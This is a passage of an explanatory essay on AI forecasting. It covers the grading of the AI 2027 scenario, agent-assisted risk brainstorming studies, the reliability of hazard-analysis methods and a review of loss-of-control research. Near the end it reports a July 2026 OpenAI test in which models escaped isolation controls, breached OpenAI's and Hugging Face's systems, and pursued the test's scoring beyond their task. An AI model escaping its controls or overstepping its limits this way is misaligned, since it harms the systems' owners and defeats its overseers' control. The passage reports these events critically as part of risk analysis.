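They also found that the story had gone wrong in mid-2026. As far as they could tell, China had not merged its AI projects or made computing power a much higher priority. Anthropic and OpenAI did not seem as secure as the fictional OpenBrain. Their largest numerical error was in forecasting how important the public would consider AI, which had not increased in the survey they used.

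The AI Futures Project's list of posts gives its newest update, dated 10 November 2026, the title *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that people should expect faster progress, but he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility.

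These forecasts concern slightly different milestones, so their dates aren't strictly comparable. But in less than two years, the group moved its expected dates two or three years later, then most of the way back to the earlier ones. Forecasters should respond to new evidence, but nobody should rely on the exact year.

### Disputes over the timeline models

The physicist who blogs as titotal published a detailed criticism in June 2025, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. It concerned the time horizon, a measure developed by the AI testing organisation METR. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that it can complete at a given success rate. In one version of the *AI 2027* model, each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4 months, the next takes 3.6 and the one after that 3.24. Even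 infinitely many doublings would take only

4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 months.

The length of tasks AI can complete therefore becomes infinite in 40 months, whether it starts at one minute or one hour. Titotal objected that the authors had too little evidence for a curve that affected the result so much, and that a curve they had shown the public didn't match their model.

Lifland defended the curve's general shape. He argued that an AI that can do everything people can do should manage tasks of any length, so the trend must steepen at some point. This is reasonable, but it doesn't establish when the steepening will start. He and his coauthors accepted some of the other criticisms and revised the model in July 2025, which moved its median 1.5 years later. They also corrected the curve. Progress on time horizons was at 66% of the pace of the mistaken curve, but at 104% of the pace of a curve that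 the model actually produced.

By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knew what time horizon an automated coder would need. They now give the most weight to *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In the simplest version of this method, the part of the uplift above 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is 2 today, that the part above 1 doubles every 5 months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 would take about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, to grow from 1 to 19, which puts the automated coder in spring 2028.

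But Kokotajlo considers 1.04 to be roughly the lowest plausible value for today's uplift. From there, the part above 1 has to grow from 0.04 to 19, which takes 8.9 doublings and delays the result to spring 2030. Measurements of uplift differ enough to affect the forecast. In a METR trial, open-source developers took longer with AI tools from early 2025 than without them. A different METR result gave an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at about 4 in April 2026, but people can easily overestimate how much a tool helps them.

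Making coding faster speeds up research by less than it speeds up coding. If coding takes half of a researcher's week and AI makes it twice as fast, the week's work takes three quarters of a week, so research goes only 1.33 times as fast.

Kokotajlo found it striking that three methods, based on uplift, revenue and time horizons, gave him almost the same date. The agreement is weaker evidence because he chose the inputs for all three. He and his co-authors tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but they concede that their existing views may have influenced their choices.

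A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* on the forum LessWrong quoted Alexander's review of an earlier forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. She had predicted spending on AI and the price of computing power fairly well, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the true figure was about 200%. That one error was enough to spoil her estimate of when advanced AI would arrive.

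Some forecasters involved in *AI 2027* expected slower progress. FutureSearch's *AI 2027* describes how the forecasting company helped write the timeline forecast but considered an early date less likely than the AI Futures team did. FutureSearch predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive, partly because a successful company might prefer selling products to racing towards AGI. A company could also do both by spending its revenue on research, and revenue has so far been one of the scenario's more accurate predictions.

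Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* reports a broader objection from Malcolm Murray, one of the writers of the International AI Safety Report. He thinks AI would need many more practical skills to bring about such a scenario, and that real-world inertia will delay any complete change in society. This argument is stronger against the later chapters, in which AI transforms the world outside the company, than against the automation of coding.

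### What matching the pace can't confirm

Nobody has graded the scenario's central claim, that training will produce a capable AI with harmful aims and its makers will not notice in time. Another LessWrong reader observed that the group can grade benchmarks and revenue precisely, but nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong.

Someone who expects future AI systems to be treacherous and someone who expects AI to remain a useful, controllable tool could both have predicted revenue of $20 billion a year for OpenAI. An observation favours one of these views only if it was less likely under the other. Tests of whether models hide their aims can provide such evidence, as can some of the 2026 incidents with AI agents.

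The scenario's accurate predictions support part of its argument. If AI had stopped improving in 2025, its dangers would have seemed much more distant. Continued progress keeps them possible, but a system could become as capable as Agent-4 without developing Agent-4's aims.

### The cost and value of detail

As with Shell's scenarios, every uncertain detail makes the whole story less probable. The chances below are invented, and each assumes the claims above it are true.

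| Claim | Chance |
|---|---|
| AI surpasses the best programmers by the end of 2027 | 30% |
| Superintelligence follows within a year | 40% |
| Its aims differ dangerously from what its makers intended | 50% |
| China has merged its main AI projects by then | 20% |
| China has also stolen an important American model | 10% |

The chance that all five are true is

0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0012, or about 0.1%.

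The first three are enough to create the danger, and their combined chance is 6%, fifty times as high. A reader who learns that China hasn't merged its projects can reject the story as written and still worry about the AI. Even the 6% excludes versions in which the same thing happens in 2031.

People often judge a story to be more likely when it includes more detail. In a study reported in 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations, and another group how likely this was to happen together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave higher estimates, although two events can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen at all. A vivid scenario can mislead its readers in the same way. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus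 of neuroscience, compared *AI 2027* to a Netflix thriller, according to The Independent.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland acknowledges that vague statements are more likely to be true, but says it is still valuable to work through a specific possibility even if it is unlikely. Because the authors had to decide who would know about Agent-3, their story about superintelligence includes a loophole in a British testing agreement. A forecast that "oversight may be inadequate" would have been more likely to be correct, but it would not have given officials a specific problem to fix.

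Detail also lets other people find mistakes. Because the group had written down what China would do and when, it could report that China had not behaved as expected. AI 2027 also cites Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario in support of the approach. That scenario anticipated American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million, but AI 2027 acknowledges that it also got many things wrong, so a list of its successes can't show how accurate it was overall.

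### Several official paths to 2030

Official bodies have mostly avoided choosing a single path. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, considers several paths to 2030 plausible. Progress could slow or level off, for example because of shortages of data or energy. It could also continue at about its recent rate, or accelerate sharply if AI starts to speed up AI research. *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories through 2030*, from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates.

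Considering a set of paths makes it harder to mistake one story for the future. *AI 2027* is a detailed version of the accelerating path, and a government that read only that scenario would have no plan for a long plateau. But a set that runs from stagnation to rapid acceleration covers almost anything that could happen, so events can hardly prove it wrong. It can also leave decision-makers with several futures that each call for a different strategy, as Shell's managers found in 1971.

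A government can test a policy against each official path and use detailed stories to find out how it would fail. Suppose it plans to have a new inspectorate ready by 2029. On the slow paths, the inspectors arrive in time. In a story like *AI 2027*, they arrive after the important decisions, so the government needs something it could do sooner, such as requiring companies to report their internal systems. Mowshowitz similarly thinks a plan is inadequate if it needs time beyond 2027 or has no fallback for a slower future.

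## Language-model agents, experts and laypeople compared at foreseeing AI risks

People imagined all the futures described so far, often over months or years, but a language model can produce dozens of possible consequences in a minute or two. *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) compared the risks that language-model agents, experts and members of the public foresaw in four uses of AI. Each agent was a language model with an assigned attitude and a set of instructions.

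### The futures wheel

All three groups used the futures wheel, a brainstorming method from the early 1970s. Someone writes a change in the centre of a page and asks, "If this occurs, then what happens next?" The answers form a ring around it. Asking the same question about each answer produces a second ring, and then a third.

One of the four uses was a griefbot, an avatar that imitates a dead relative using records such as old messages. With griefbots in the centre, the agents' first ring included families talking to the avatars daily and lawmakers regulating how anyone may represent the dead. In the second, relatives quarrelled over the avatars and sued one another for misusing them. In the third, society was fragmenting and the courts were overloaded.

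The first two steps are easy to picture. One sister talks to their late mother's avatar at breakfast, the other wants it deleted, and they end up in court. The third step is much bigger, because a country's courts would fall behind only after an enormous number of such disputes. Wheels also grow quickly, and one that the agents made for a chatbot companion had 19 consequences in the first ring, 60 in the second and 100 in the third.

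### Six agents and 84 people

The four uses ranged from a familiar product to an idea nobody had built. Other researchers had advised against this kind of exercise for very early-stage technologies, because people struggle to imagine their effects. Fröhling and colleagues wanted to know whether agents could do better.

| Use of AI | Stage of development | Experts who drew wheels |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot companion for lonely people | In wide use | Software engineers, product developers, designers |
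| Soft toy that answers children's science questions | Early versions in homes | Teachers and other school staff |
| Griefbot | Small trials | Psychologists |
| "Death app" that matches people who want to end their lives with providers | Idea only | Doctors and nurses |

The researchers ran six copies of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave each a different attitude to AI, from alarmed to enthusiastic. In a pilot without these attitudes, more than 90% of the third-ring consequences were risks. The agents worked separately and then sorted their own consequences into risks and benefits, after which another model removed the duplicates. The team repeated this 30 times for each use. One run took roughly two minutes and cost about seven cents.

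Forty-two experts and 42 laypeople in the United States each drew a wheel alone on a screen. Eighteen in each group could ask an AI for suggestions. The other 24 in each group worked unaided, six for each use.

On average, a griefbot run produced 110 consequences. Of these, 58 were risks, and 47 of those remained after the model removed duplicates. The toy produced the fewest, with 27 risks left. According to the paper's main text, unaided experts found 7 to 17 risks per use and laypeople found 14 to 20. The appendix instead gives a total of 33 for each group across all four uses. On either count, six agents listed more risks than six people did. Experts who could ask for AI help listed 23 to 32 per use, about as many as the agents.

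### How the raters scored the risks

Fröhling and colleagues asked outsiders to judge their list of risks, whereas the eight MILTON researchers had reviewed their own. They recruited 290 people who worked in management, design, software, law or health care. 170 of them rated the risks identified by the agents, and 120 rated those identified by people. The raters saw one risk at a time and didn't know where it had come from.

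They judged whether a risk was *systemic*, yes or no, and rated its likelihood on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The definition of systemic, taken from European Union guidance on AI, covered significant effects on international markets, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if they could spread widely. The table gives the average ratings for three of the uses, with the agents' score first and the unaided people's second.

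| Rating | AI toy | Griefbot | Death app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ratings that called the risk systemic | 86% / 68% | 78% / 52% | 78% / 63% |
| Likelihood (1 to 5) | 3.79 / 3.71 | 3.71 / 3.12 | 3.79 / 3.81 |
| Severity (1 to 5) | 3.69 / 3.44 | 3.68 / 3.40 | 3.78 / 3.54 |
| Rater had not heard of the risk before (1 to 5) | 2.88 / 3.11 | 2.95 / 2.78 | 2.88 / 2.98 |
| Rater would need to understand a lot before using it (1 to 5) | 3.60 / 2.54 | 3.63 / 2.75 | 3.65 / 2.95 |

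The agents' risks were more often systemic for all three uses, partly because the prompt for the third ring defined systemic consequences and told the agents to list them. A high score therefore shows that the model followed its instructions, which is useful, but not that it understands society better than a psychologist does.

According to the paper's summary, raters judged the experts' risks more likely than the agents'. In the table, however, the agents' average score was well above the humans' for the griefbot and nearly the same for the other two uses. The human average combines experts with laypeople, so the experts alone may have scored higher. The laypeople's griefbot risks included "Society could collapse" and "A lot of people could die", which may have lowered the combined score.

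The raters were not asked about emotion, so the finding that laypeople raised more emotional concerns rests on the researchers' own reading of the lists. The contrast is still easy to see between one layperson's comment on the griefbot, "I would feel more disconnected from the world", and an agent's warning that "regulatory compliance costs surge sharply for international companies".

### Why a plausible risk may not be a real one

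The raters also scored how plausible the risks were, and the agents' risks averaged about 3.8 out of 5. These scores reflect what the raters believed after reading a sentence. Nobody compared the risks with actual events, and such a comparison would have been impossible for the death app.

The likelihood question also gave no date or quantity, so a rater who expects some children to become lonelier might give a high score to the agents' claim that social isolation among children "is widespread". Wording matters too, because the researchers told the agents to state each consequence as a certainty, while people often wrote that something "could" happen. It is much easier to agree that "Identity theft could occur" than that the exploitation of children's data has become normal.

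The researchers also interviewed seven specialists, whom they call "domain leaders", about the toy, the griefbot and the death app. The term overstates their seniority, since four were doctoral students, but they had studied subjects such as mourning technology and palliative care. They often disagreed about which risks were systemic. For the death app, one accepted 58% of the risks the agents proposed and another accepted 92%. The specialists rejected some risks, such as data breaches, because those apply to any AI system. One doubted that anybody could trace a collapse of social cohesion to griefbots.

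Millions of people already use chatbot companions, so researchers could test some of the predicted risks instead of relying on opinion. One risk the agents listed was that traditional support networks would weaken. Researchers could follow new users and similar non-users for a year and count how often each group saw friends. This would test the early steps in the chain, but not whether they lead to "widespread social unrest".

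### New ideas or familiar ones

The novelty scores are little evidence that the agents were more original than people. The agents averaged below 3 out of 5 for all four uses, and unaided people scored slightly higher on the toy and the death app. The scores also depend on what the raters happened to have read.

Novelty scores can be misleading. In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) had agents play people with an interest in a chatbot companion, such as a parent, a pharmacist and a product manager, and passed ideas between them through a network. The parent agent warned that users might rely on the chatbot too much and neglect real relationships. This risk received the top novelty score, although Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research had already described it.

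The researchers report that their best network scored about 1.1 points higher for novelty, on a five-point scale, than a single model did. But they scored only risks that matched one of the 244 that 45 AI practitioners had written in workshops. Any risk an agent produced that no practitioner had written received no score, so the comparison left out the ideas most likely to be new. The systems also missed many of the practitioners' risks, as 136 of the 244 matched nothing from any system the researchers tried.

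Fröhling and colleagues write that agents can find risks nobody has categorised before, but they also write that language models rearrange what people have already anticipated. These claims are hard to reconcile. The second is more cautious and fits the evidence better, because the team did not search the literature to check whether each risk was new. A rearranged idea can still help a toy company that has never considered it.

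To show that agents find new risks, researchers could use a model whose training data stop at a known date. They would compare its list of risks with everything published by then, and later check whether any risks missing from that literature had occurred. They should also try stronger models. The team chose GPT-4.1 mini largely because it was cheap and fast. In their trial, GPT-5 listed about 50% more consequences, though that doesn't necessarily make its list better.

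The seven specialists added 19 risks. One asked what would happen if a child told the toy about abuse and the message never reached a school or the police. Another expected griefbots to take over funeral arrangements from families and religious communities. The specialists also mentioned electronic waste from discarded toys, while neither the agents nor the people who drew wheels had listed any environmental risks.

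### Agents for breadth, experts for judgement

Fröhling and colleagues propose that agents write a long list of risks and that people then remove the weak entries, add what is missing and relate the rest to real life. Several specialists said the list spared them from starting with a blank page. But before showing it to them, the researchers had asked only about immediate consequences, so it is unclear how many of the list's longer-term risks the specialists would have thought of anyway. To justify this division of labour, researchers would have to show that it finds more real risks than experts find without the list in the same time, including the time spent reading it.

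Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, ran ten workshops with 54 people, in which half the teams could ask an AI for help. For a chatbot companion, the assisted teams listed 48% more impacts than the unassisted teams, but this figure includes benefits and remedies. They listed only 20% more risks (96 compared with 80). For a system that allocates donated kidneys, they listed 46 risks compared with 42. Raters found the assisted teams' chatbot risks more plausible, likelier and more severe, but not significantly more novel. Only three assisted and three unassisted teams worked on the chatbot, and two of each on the kidney system, so one unusually productive team could account for the difference in numbers.

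Govers and colleagues also noticed that people identified more systemic and longer-term risks than the AI did, the reverse of what Fröhling and colleagues found. Different instructions probably explain much of this discrepancy. The workshop teams had to find risks that a software developer could act on, and their AI tool mostly suggested problems with what the model could or couldn't do. Whether a model suggests systemic risks may therefore depend more on what it is asked for than on the model itself.

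In the other experiment, Zhou and colleagues asked 11 teams of young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, to draw futures wheels starting from a list of risks. Six teams received a list written by agents, and five received one written by the AI practitioners.

| Average number of risks per team | Started from agents' list | Started from practitioners' list |
|---|---|---|
| First ring | 5.2 | 5.2 |
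| Second ring | 8.7 | 5.2 |
| Third ring | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| Total | 21.1 | 15.6 |

This supports the idea that agents can help people think further ahead. But the researchers counted the risks without asking anyone to judge them, and all the extra ones were in the outer rings, where a consequence depends on more uncertain steps. Every team started with a list, so the experiment doesn't show how much either list helped. Daniele Quercia of Nokia Bell Labs is an author of all three studies, and no independent group has repeated them yet.

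There is less evidence that experts can pick out the real risks. Researchers could test this by taking incorrect predictions about older technologies, rewriting them so that nobody recognises them, adding them to the predictions that experts review, and counting how many the experts reject. They should also run the test under time pressure, because one participant told Govers and colleagues that when time was short, the team became "less critical of what the tool said".

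Participants in those workshops generally preferred to develop their own ideas before asking the AI. Experts could likewise finish their own list before seeing the agents' list. This would keep the agents' suggestions from narrowing the experts' thinking, and comparing the two lists would show what the agents had added.

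## Whether these methods find the right risks

The people who rated the griefbot and toy risks could judge only how plausible each one sounded. Safety researchers have used a stricter test on methods such as the broken-links analysis of MILTON. They ask several people to apply the same method to the same system, then compare the results with one another and with a reference analysis by experts, and so far the agreement has been mediocre.

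### Hits, misses and false alarms

A method is *reliable* if it gives the same results when different people use it, or when one person uses it twice. It is *valid* if the results are correct. Suppose an analyst reviews 100 things that might go wrong with the pharmacy robot and marks 20 as real risks. An expert panel also marked 20, and 12 items are on both lists.

| | Panel marked it | Panel did not mark it |
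|---|---|---|
| Analyst marked it | 12 hits | 8 false alarms |
| Analyst did not mark it | 8 misses | 72 correct rejections |

The *hit rate* is the share of the panel's risks that the analyst found. The *false alarm rate* is the share of the other items that the analyst marked by mistake:

hit rate = 12 ÷ (12 + 8) = 0.6

false alarm rate = 8 ÷ (8 + 72) = 0.1

A low false alarm rate is easy to achieve when there are many wrong answers to leave out. An analyst who marked nothing would score a perfect zero. The Matthews correlation coefficient avoids this problem by using all four numbers. It multiplies hits by correct rejections, subtracts false alarms times misses, and divides by the square root of the four row and column totals multiplied together. Perfect agreement scores 1, and two unrelated lists score 0. Here the result is

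(12 × 72 − 8 × 8) ÷ √(20 × 20 × 80 × 80) = 800 ÷ 1,600 = 0.5.

Researchers measure reliability with the same formula but replace the panel's list with a second analyst's. If a colleague marks the same 20 items, the two analysts score 1 for reliability, but each scores only 0.5 against the panel because they missed the same eight risks. Agreement therefore doesn't show that analysts are right, but if they disagree about an item, at least one of them must be wrong, so an unreliable method can't be valid for everyone who uses it.

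### Thirty analysts and one car crash

Adam Hulme of the University of the Sunshine Coast and his colleagues tested three methods of risk assessment. One was the broken-links analysis that McLean's team used for MILTON. Another, STPA, is used to identify ways in which control of a system could fail. The third, Net-HARMS, is used to identify risks in each task and then new risks that arise when those risks interact. Participants applied the methods on two occasions. All three methods showed weak to moderate reliability and validity, with no significant differences between them. Participants identified the most risks with STPA, but it was no more accurate than the other methods.

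*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), by the same group, gives more detailed figures for three related methods that analysts use after an accident. Thirty people who worked in safety or human factors learned the methods in a one-day workshop and practised on the *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster. They then analysed a 2018 crash in Arizona in which an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and analysed it again four weeks later.

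The methods organise the causes of an accident differently. AcciMap places them on levels running from government down to equipment and draws lines between related causes. STAMP-CAST assigns each cause to a failure of control or feedback. AcciNet assigns each one to a task in a network much like MILTON's. The table gives the typical Matthews correlations. Hulme's group compared analysts using the 10 participants it selected for their experience.

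| Method | Same analyst, four weeks apart | Different analysts |
|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| STAMP-CAST | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| AcciNet | 0.48 | 0.34 |

Analysts thus agreed with their own earlier work only about as well as the analyst in the pharmacy example agreed with the panel. Hulme's group treated a correlation of 0.8 as strong, and all the methods fell well below that. Different analysts agreed most when using STAMP-CAST, perhaps because its categories were simpler and they had only 17 causes to sort, compared with 37 for AcciMap and 35 for AcciNet.

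The weakest results were for the relationships analysts drew between causes. Analysts' average hit rate against their own earlier work was 0.76 for placing causes on AcciMap's levels, but 0.36 for drawing relationships, where only four of the 30 reached moderate to high agreement with themselves. Between different analysts, the typical hit rate for relationships was 0.27.

This matters for the MILTON study because a broken-links analysis starts from the links. If two teams draw different networks, they will break different links and list different risks, even if both follow the procedure carefully. A broken-nodes analysis has the same problem because the analyst follows the lines drawn in the network.

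Two smaller studies that Hulme's group reviewed had similar results. In one, four independent analyses of the *Sewol* ferry disaster in South Korea overlapped by 65% when they used STAMP-CAST and 38% when they used AcciMap. The causes found with the two methods overlapped by as little as 8%. In the other, three teams used AcciMap on a health care case and drew 15, 31 and 21 links. They agreed more about physical events than about the organisations behind them.

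Participants in the car crash study were mostly new to the methods and had an hour for each analysis, while the MILTON researchers were specialists who spent days on theirs. The participants' easier task partly offset these disadvantages. They were analysing a real crash that had been officially investigated, and Hulme's group gave them the list of causes, so they only had to sort and connect them. People describing a system in 2050 have to invent the list as well. Expertise probably improves agreement, but nobody has measured how much it would help with an invented system.

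Salmon helped run the workshops, and an earlier article by his group, *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics*, lists reliability and validity among the field's fundamental challenges.

### Does it help to combine several lists?

If individuals miss many risks, pooling their work may help. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat, Salmon and Goode compared two groups' use of Net-HARMS with an expert analysis. Individuals in both groups performed poorly, but validity improved significantly when the researchers combined everyone's answers.

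Suppose a second analyst of the pharmacy robot also scores 12 hits and 8 false alarms. Five of her hits are risks that the first analyst missed, and none of her false alarms match the first analyst's. Together they have 17 hits and 3 misses, so the hit rate rises from 0.6 to 0.85. But they have 16 false alarms instead of 8, so the correlation rises only from 0.5 to 0.55. Hulme's group warns about this effect, since combining unreliable analyses can add noise as fast as it adds information.

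How much the extra false alarms matter depends on how the hospital uses the list. Staff can discuss 16 unnecessary items in an afternoon, but building a control for each would be expensive. Missing a risk that could kill patients is usually worse than discussing one that couldn't, so pooling makes sense as a first step if somebody then checks the entries.

Some false alarms may also be real risks. When Dallat and colleagues asked experts to review the items that participants had supposedly marked by mistake, the experts thought some might be credible, so the participants may have done better than their scores suggest. Two of the study's three authors had written the reference analysis, and experts had reviewed it, but it was evidently incomplete. A score against such a list measures agreement with particular experts, who can also miss risks.

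The group's accident analysis methods were tested in a similar way. Hulme, in *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, reports that their results agreed only moderately with an expert analysis and concludes that the methods did not reach satisfactory validity.

### Checking a system that does not exist

For a device that already exists, researchers can ask analysts to predict people's mistakes, then watch people use the device and check which predictions were right. This tests *predictive validity* without relying on experts' opinions. MILTON doesn't exist, so researchers can only compare one group's list of predictions with another's, which measures agreement between people who all lack experience of the system.

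Waiting until somebody builds the system solves only part of the problem. The real version will differ from the description, so a risk may fail to appear because the designers chose another arrangement. They may even have changed the design because of the warning. And a dangerous event can be rare. If a failure has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance of ten years without it is

0.99¹⁰ = 0.90, or 90%.

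Ten quiet years would therefore be poor evidence that the analyst had raised a false alarm.

Researchers could still test the methods on older systems. They could give analysts a system's plans from before it went into use, ask them to list the risks, and compare the list with the accidents that followed. The analysts would have to know little about the system's history, and the records would include only failures that somebody noticed. Even so, such comparisons would show whether one method regularly finds more of the real problems than another. Reliability is easier to check, because it only requires a second team to repeat the analysis.

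### From "if" to "now"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann raised a more basic objection in "If and Then: A Critique of Speculative NanoEthics" (2007), which discusses nanotechnology and human enhancement. He criticized discussions that begin with a reasonable conditional, such as "if people could stop ageing, they would face hard questions about who should receive the treatment". As the discussion goes on, the "if" drops out, and the hard questions become a problem that society must deal with now. Nordmann called this a "radical foreshortening of the conditional". He also thought that ethical concern is scarce, so debating an implausible future takes attention away from present problems.

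People can make the same mistake with an envisioned world. The claim "If a general AI ran the roads, it might hide its plans" is about an imagined system. It doesn't by itself show that governments must prepare for an AI that hides its plans. That conclusion needs further support, including some reason to think that such a system is likely and that preparing now would help. People dropped the "if" from the colonel's drone story when they shared it as news. Tetlock's experiments on scenarios suggest that imagining a future in detail can make this mistake easier.

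Rebecca Roache, another philosopher, replied to such criticism in "Ethics, Speculation, and Values" (2008). She argued that people should direct their attention to what matters most, which need not be what is current or most likely. An unlikely disaster can deserve some work if it would be bad enough. This answers the claim that speculation is always a waste, but speculators must still show that a disaster is probable enough to deserve attention. Otherwise, people could generate urgent problems without limit by inventing sufficiently terrible stories.

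The main argument for starting early comes from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change early in its life, but nobody knows then what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and industries depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Dekker and Woods described the same problem within a single project.

The Collingridge dilemma doesn't show that early predictions are accurate. If two teams would list quite different risks, a government that acts on one team's list may pay for the wrong precautions and then find them hard to change. Collingridge thought it was more important to keep decisions easy to correct than to forecast better. A road authority could follow his advice by insisting on a contract that lets it replace the AI supplier. This would help with many risks, including ones nobody has listed.

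Nordmann's and Collingridge's arguments are compatible if the response to a risk is in proportion to the evidence for it. An imagined risk can justify a cheap change, like the one to the Australian aircraft's specification, even when it would not justify banning a technology or spending billions. The decision is harder when an effective precaution is expensive and would take longer to build than the system itself.

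### Ten researchers, one set of questions

In 2023, ten human factors researchers, several of whom had worked on MILTON, each independently answered the same three questions about AGI: what its main risks are, which ideas from human factors matter most, and how the field can help. The published article kept their answers almost unchanged. It is therefore a better guide to the range of opinion than the MILTON study, whose contributors revised their work until they agreed.

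Nancy Cooke, who studies teams of people and machines at Arizona State University, does not think AGI is possible, because people and AI are intelligent in different ways. She also sees no reason to want it, and would rather have narrow systems that do dull, dirty or dangerous work or complement human abilities. Even if someone did build AGI, she expects its risks to be no different from those of earlier technologies such as guns and planes, which people can use well or badly.

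Missy Cummings, a professor of robotics at George Mason University, was more worried about people who think that AGI has already arrived. Some Tesla drivers have climbed into the back seat because the car seemed able to drive itself. She expected that somebody would eventually die after trusting ChatGPT's medical advice because it had seemed reliable on an easier question. Trusting a system too much is a risk even when the system isn't very capable.

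Tony Carden, an ergonomist at the Australian regulator WorkSafe Victoria, accepted that AGI might be catastrophic if its values diverged from people's or if people misused it. He also expected it to inherit the problems of existing AI, such as biased training data. But he thought researchers had neglected the hazards that could arise early in AGI's development.

The others differed as well. Chris Baber doubted that developers could make AI safe by aligning it with human values, because that assumes they can quantify those values. Gemma Read worried that an AI might decide that people cause the world's problems, or look after them so well that they lost their sense of purpose. Peter Hancock expected human factors to have little influence, since companies adopt its advice mainly when it helps them make money.

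These answers were short, and a researcher who left out a risk may still have considered it serious, so the answers can't be scored for reliability as Hulme's group scored the crash analyses. But they show how much a risk assessment depends on decisions made before the method is applied. A team led by Cooke might not have analysed an AGI at all, and one led by Cummings would probably have studied drivers who trust today's automation. Following the broken-links procedure perfectly would not have led either team to MILTON's list.

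In 2023, Cummings called ChatGPT "unquestionably narrow". That description doesn't fit the leading models of 2026, but her concern about overtrust applies to them at least as strongly. Cooke may still be right that machines don't think like people, but they can be dangerous without resembling people. Events in July 2026 made Carden's neglected category much easier to take seriously.

### What 81 papers took for granted

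A review can examine the assumptions behind a whole literature in a similar way. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed academic papers on the risk that AI could escape human control and cause a catastrophe. They searched two databases in September 2024, found 233 entries and ended up with 81 peer-reviewed papers. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper.

Their most striking finding was that almost none of the papers discussed the conditions an out-of-control AI would depend on, such as investment, chips, data centres, companies and politics. The papers mostly treated AI as a separate agent whose abilities keep growing. One exception, by the philosopher David Thorstad, argued that physical limits and diminishing returns from research could slow that growth.

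The reviewers also found that many papers defined dangerous AI by comparing it with people, and that some assumed it would become conscious without explaining how. Other papers calculated the probability of disaster or of AGI by a certain date. Bareis and colleagues argue that such numbers make speculation seem precise and objective. They recommend paying less attention to the worst imaginable outcome and more to how companies and institutions build and use AI.

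The criticism about missing conditions is useful. MILTON does better on this point than most of the 81 papers because its network includes many of the organisations around the AI, though not an outside supplier.

The criticism of numbers is less convincing. Numbers can give a false impression of precision, but they also let others find out that a forecaster was wrong, as they did when *AI 2027* was graded. A paper that says only that disaster is "plausible" avoids false precision but is almost impossible to correct. The reviewers are right that some authors bring in consciousness without good reason, but the argument that people could lose control of AI doesn't depend on it. A system could get around its restrictions because that helps it complete a task, whether or not it is conscious.

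Bareis and colleagues left out books, blogs and other work without peer review, although they note that such work dominates this debate. Their review is therefore evidence about only one part of the academic literature. The companies developing AI and the organisations testing it publish much of their most detailed evidence elsewhere. Their search also ended almost two years before one of the companies developing AI lost control of its own models.

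### Loss of control during a test

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and the company had designed controls to isolate them from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got round those controls and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An unreleased OpenAI research model did most of this. The models also communicated through unauthorised channels.

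Fortune (2026) reported in July that, according to OpenAI, the models were acting "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem" and without malicious intent. Fortune described them as looking for answers to help them pass the test. METR, which examined the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, later judged that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. On either account, the models went far beyond the task while still pursuing something connected with it.

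CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the breach, and that the company blamed a failure of alignment as much as a failure of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

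Much of this evidence comes from OpenAI, whose models were responsible. The outside analysis by METR and Redwood runs to 91 pages, but OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The analysis is therefore better evidence of how the agents worked together during the attack than of how the behaviour developed over the months before.

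The table compares the incident with the risks that researchers had imagined for MILTON and the combat aircraft.

| | Imagined systems | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | A finished system at work on the roads or in combat | Internal tests of models, mainly one that had not been released |
| Number of AIs | One general AI in charge | Many agents working together, about 700 of them in the attack by METR's count |
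| Reason for the harm | The AI pursues a goal at the expense of other values | The models pursued something connected with the test at the expense of their limits |
| What the people in charge knew | The AI might withhold its plans from them | Warning signs were available, but the company missed them or did not act |

The closest match is in the third row. Salmon's group had identified this risk as one of the most critical, and the incident shows that an AI can cause this kind of harm without matching the group's description of AGI.

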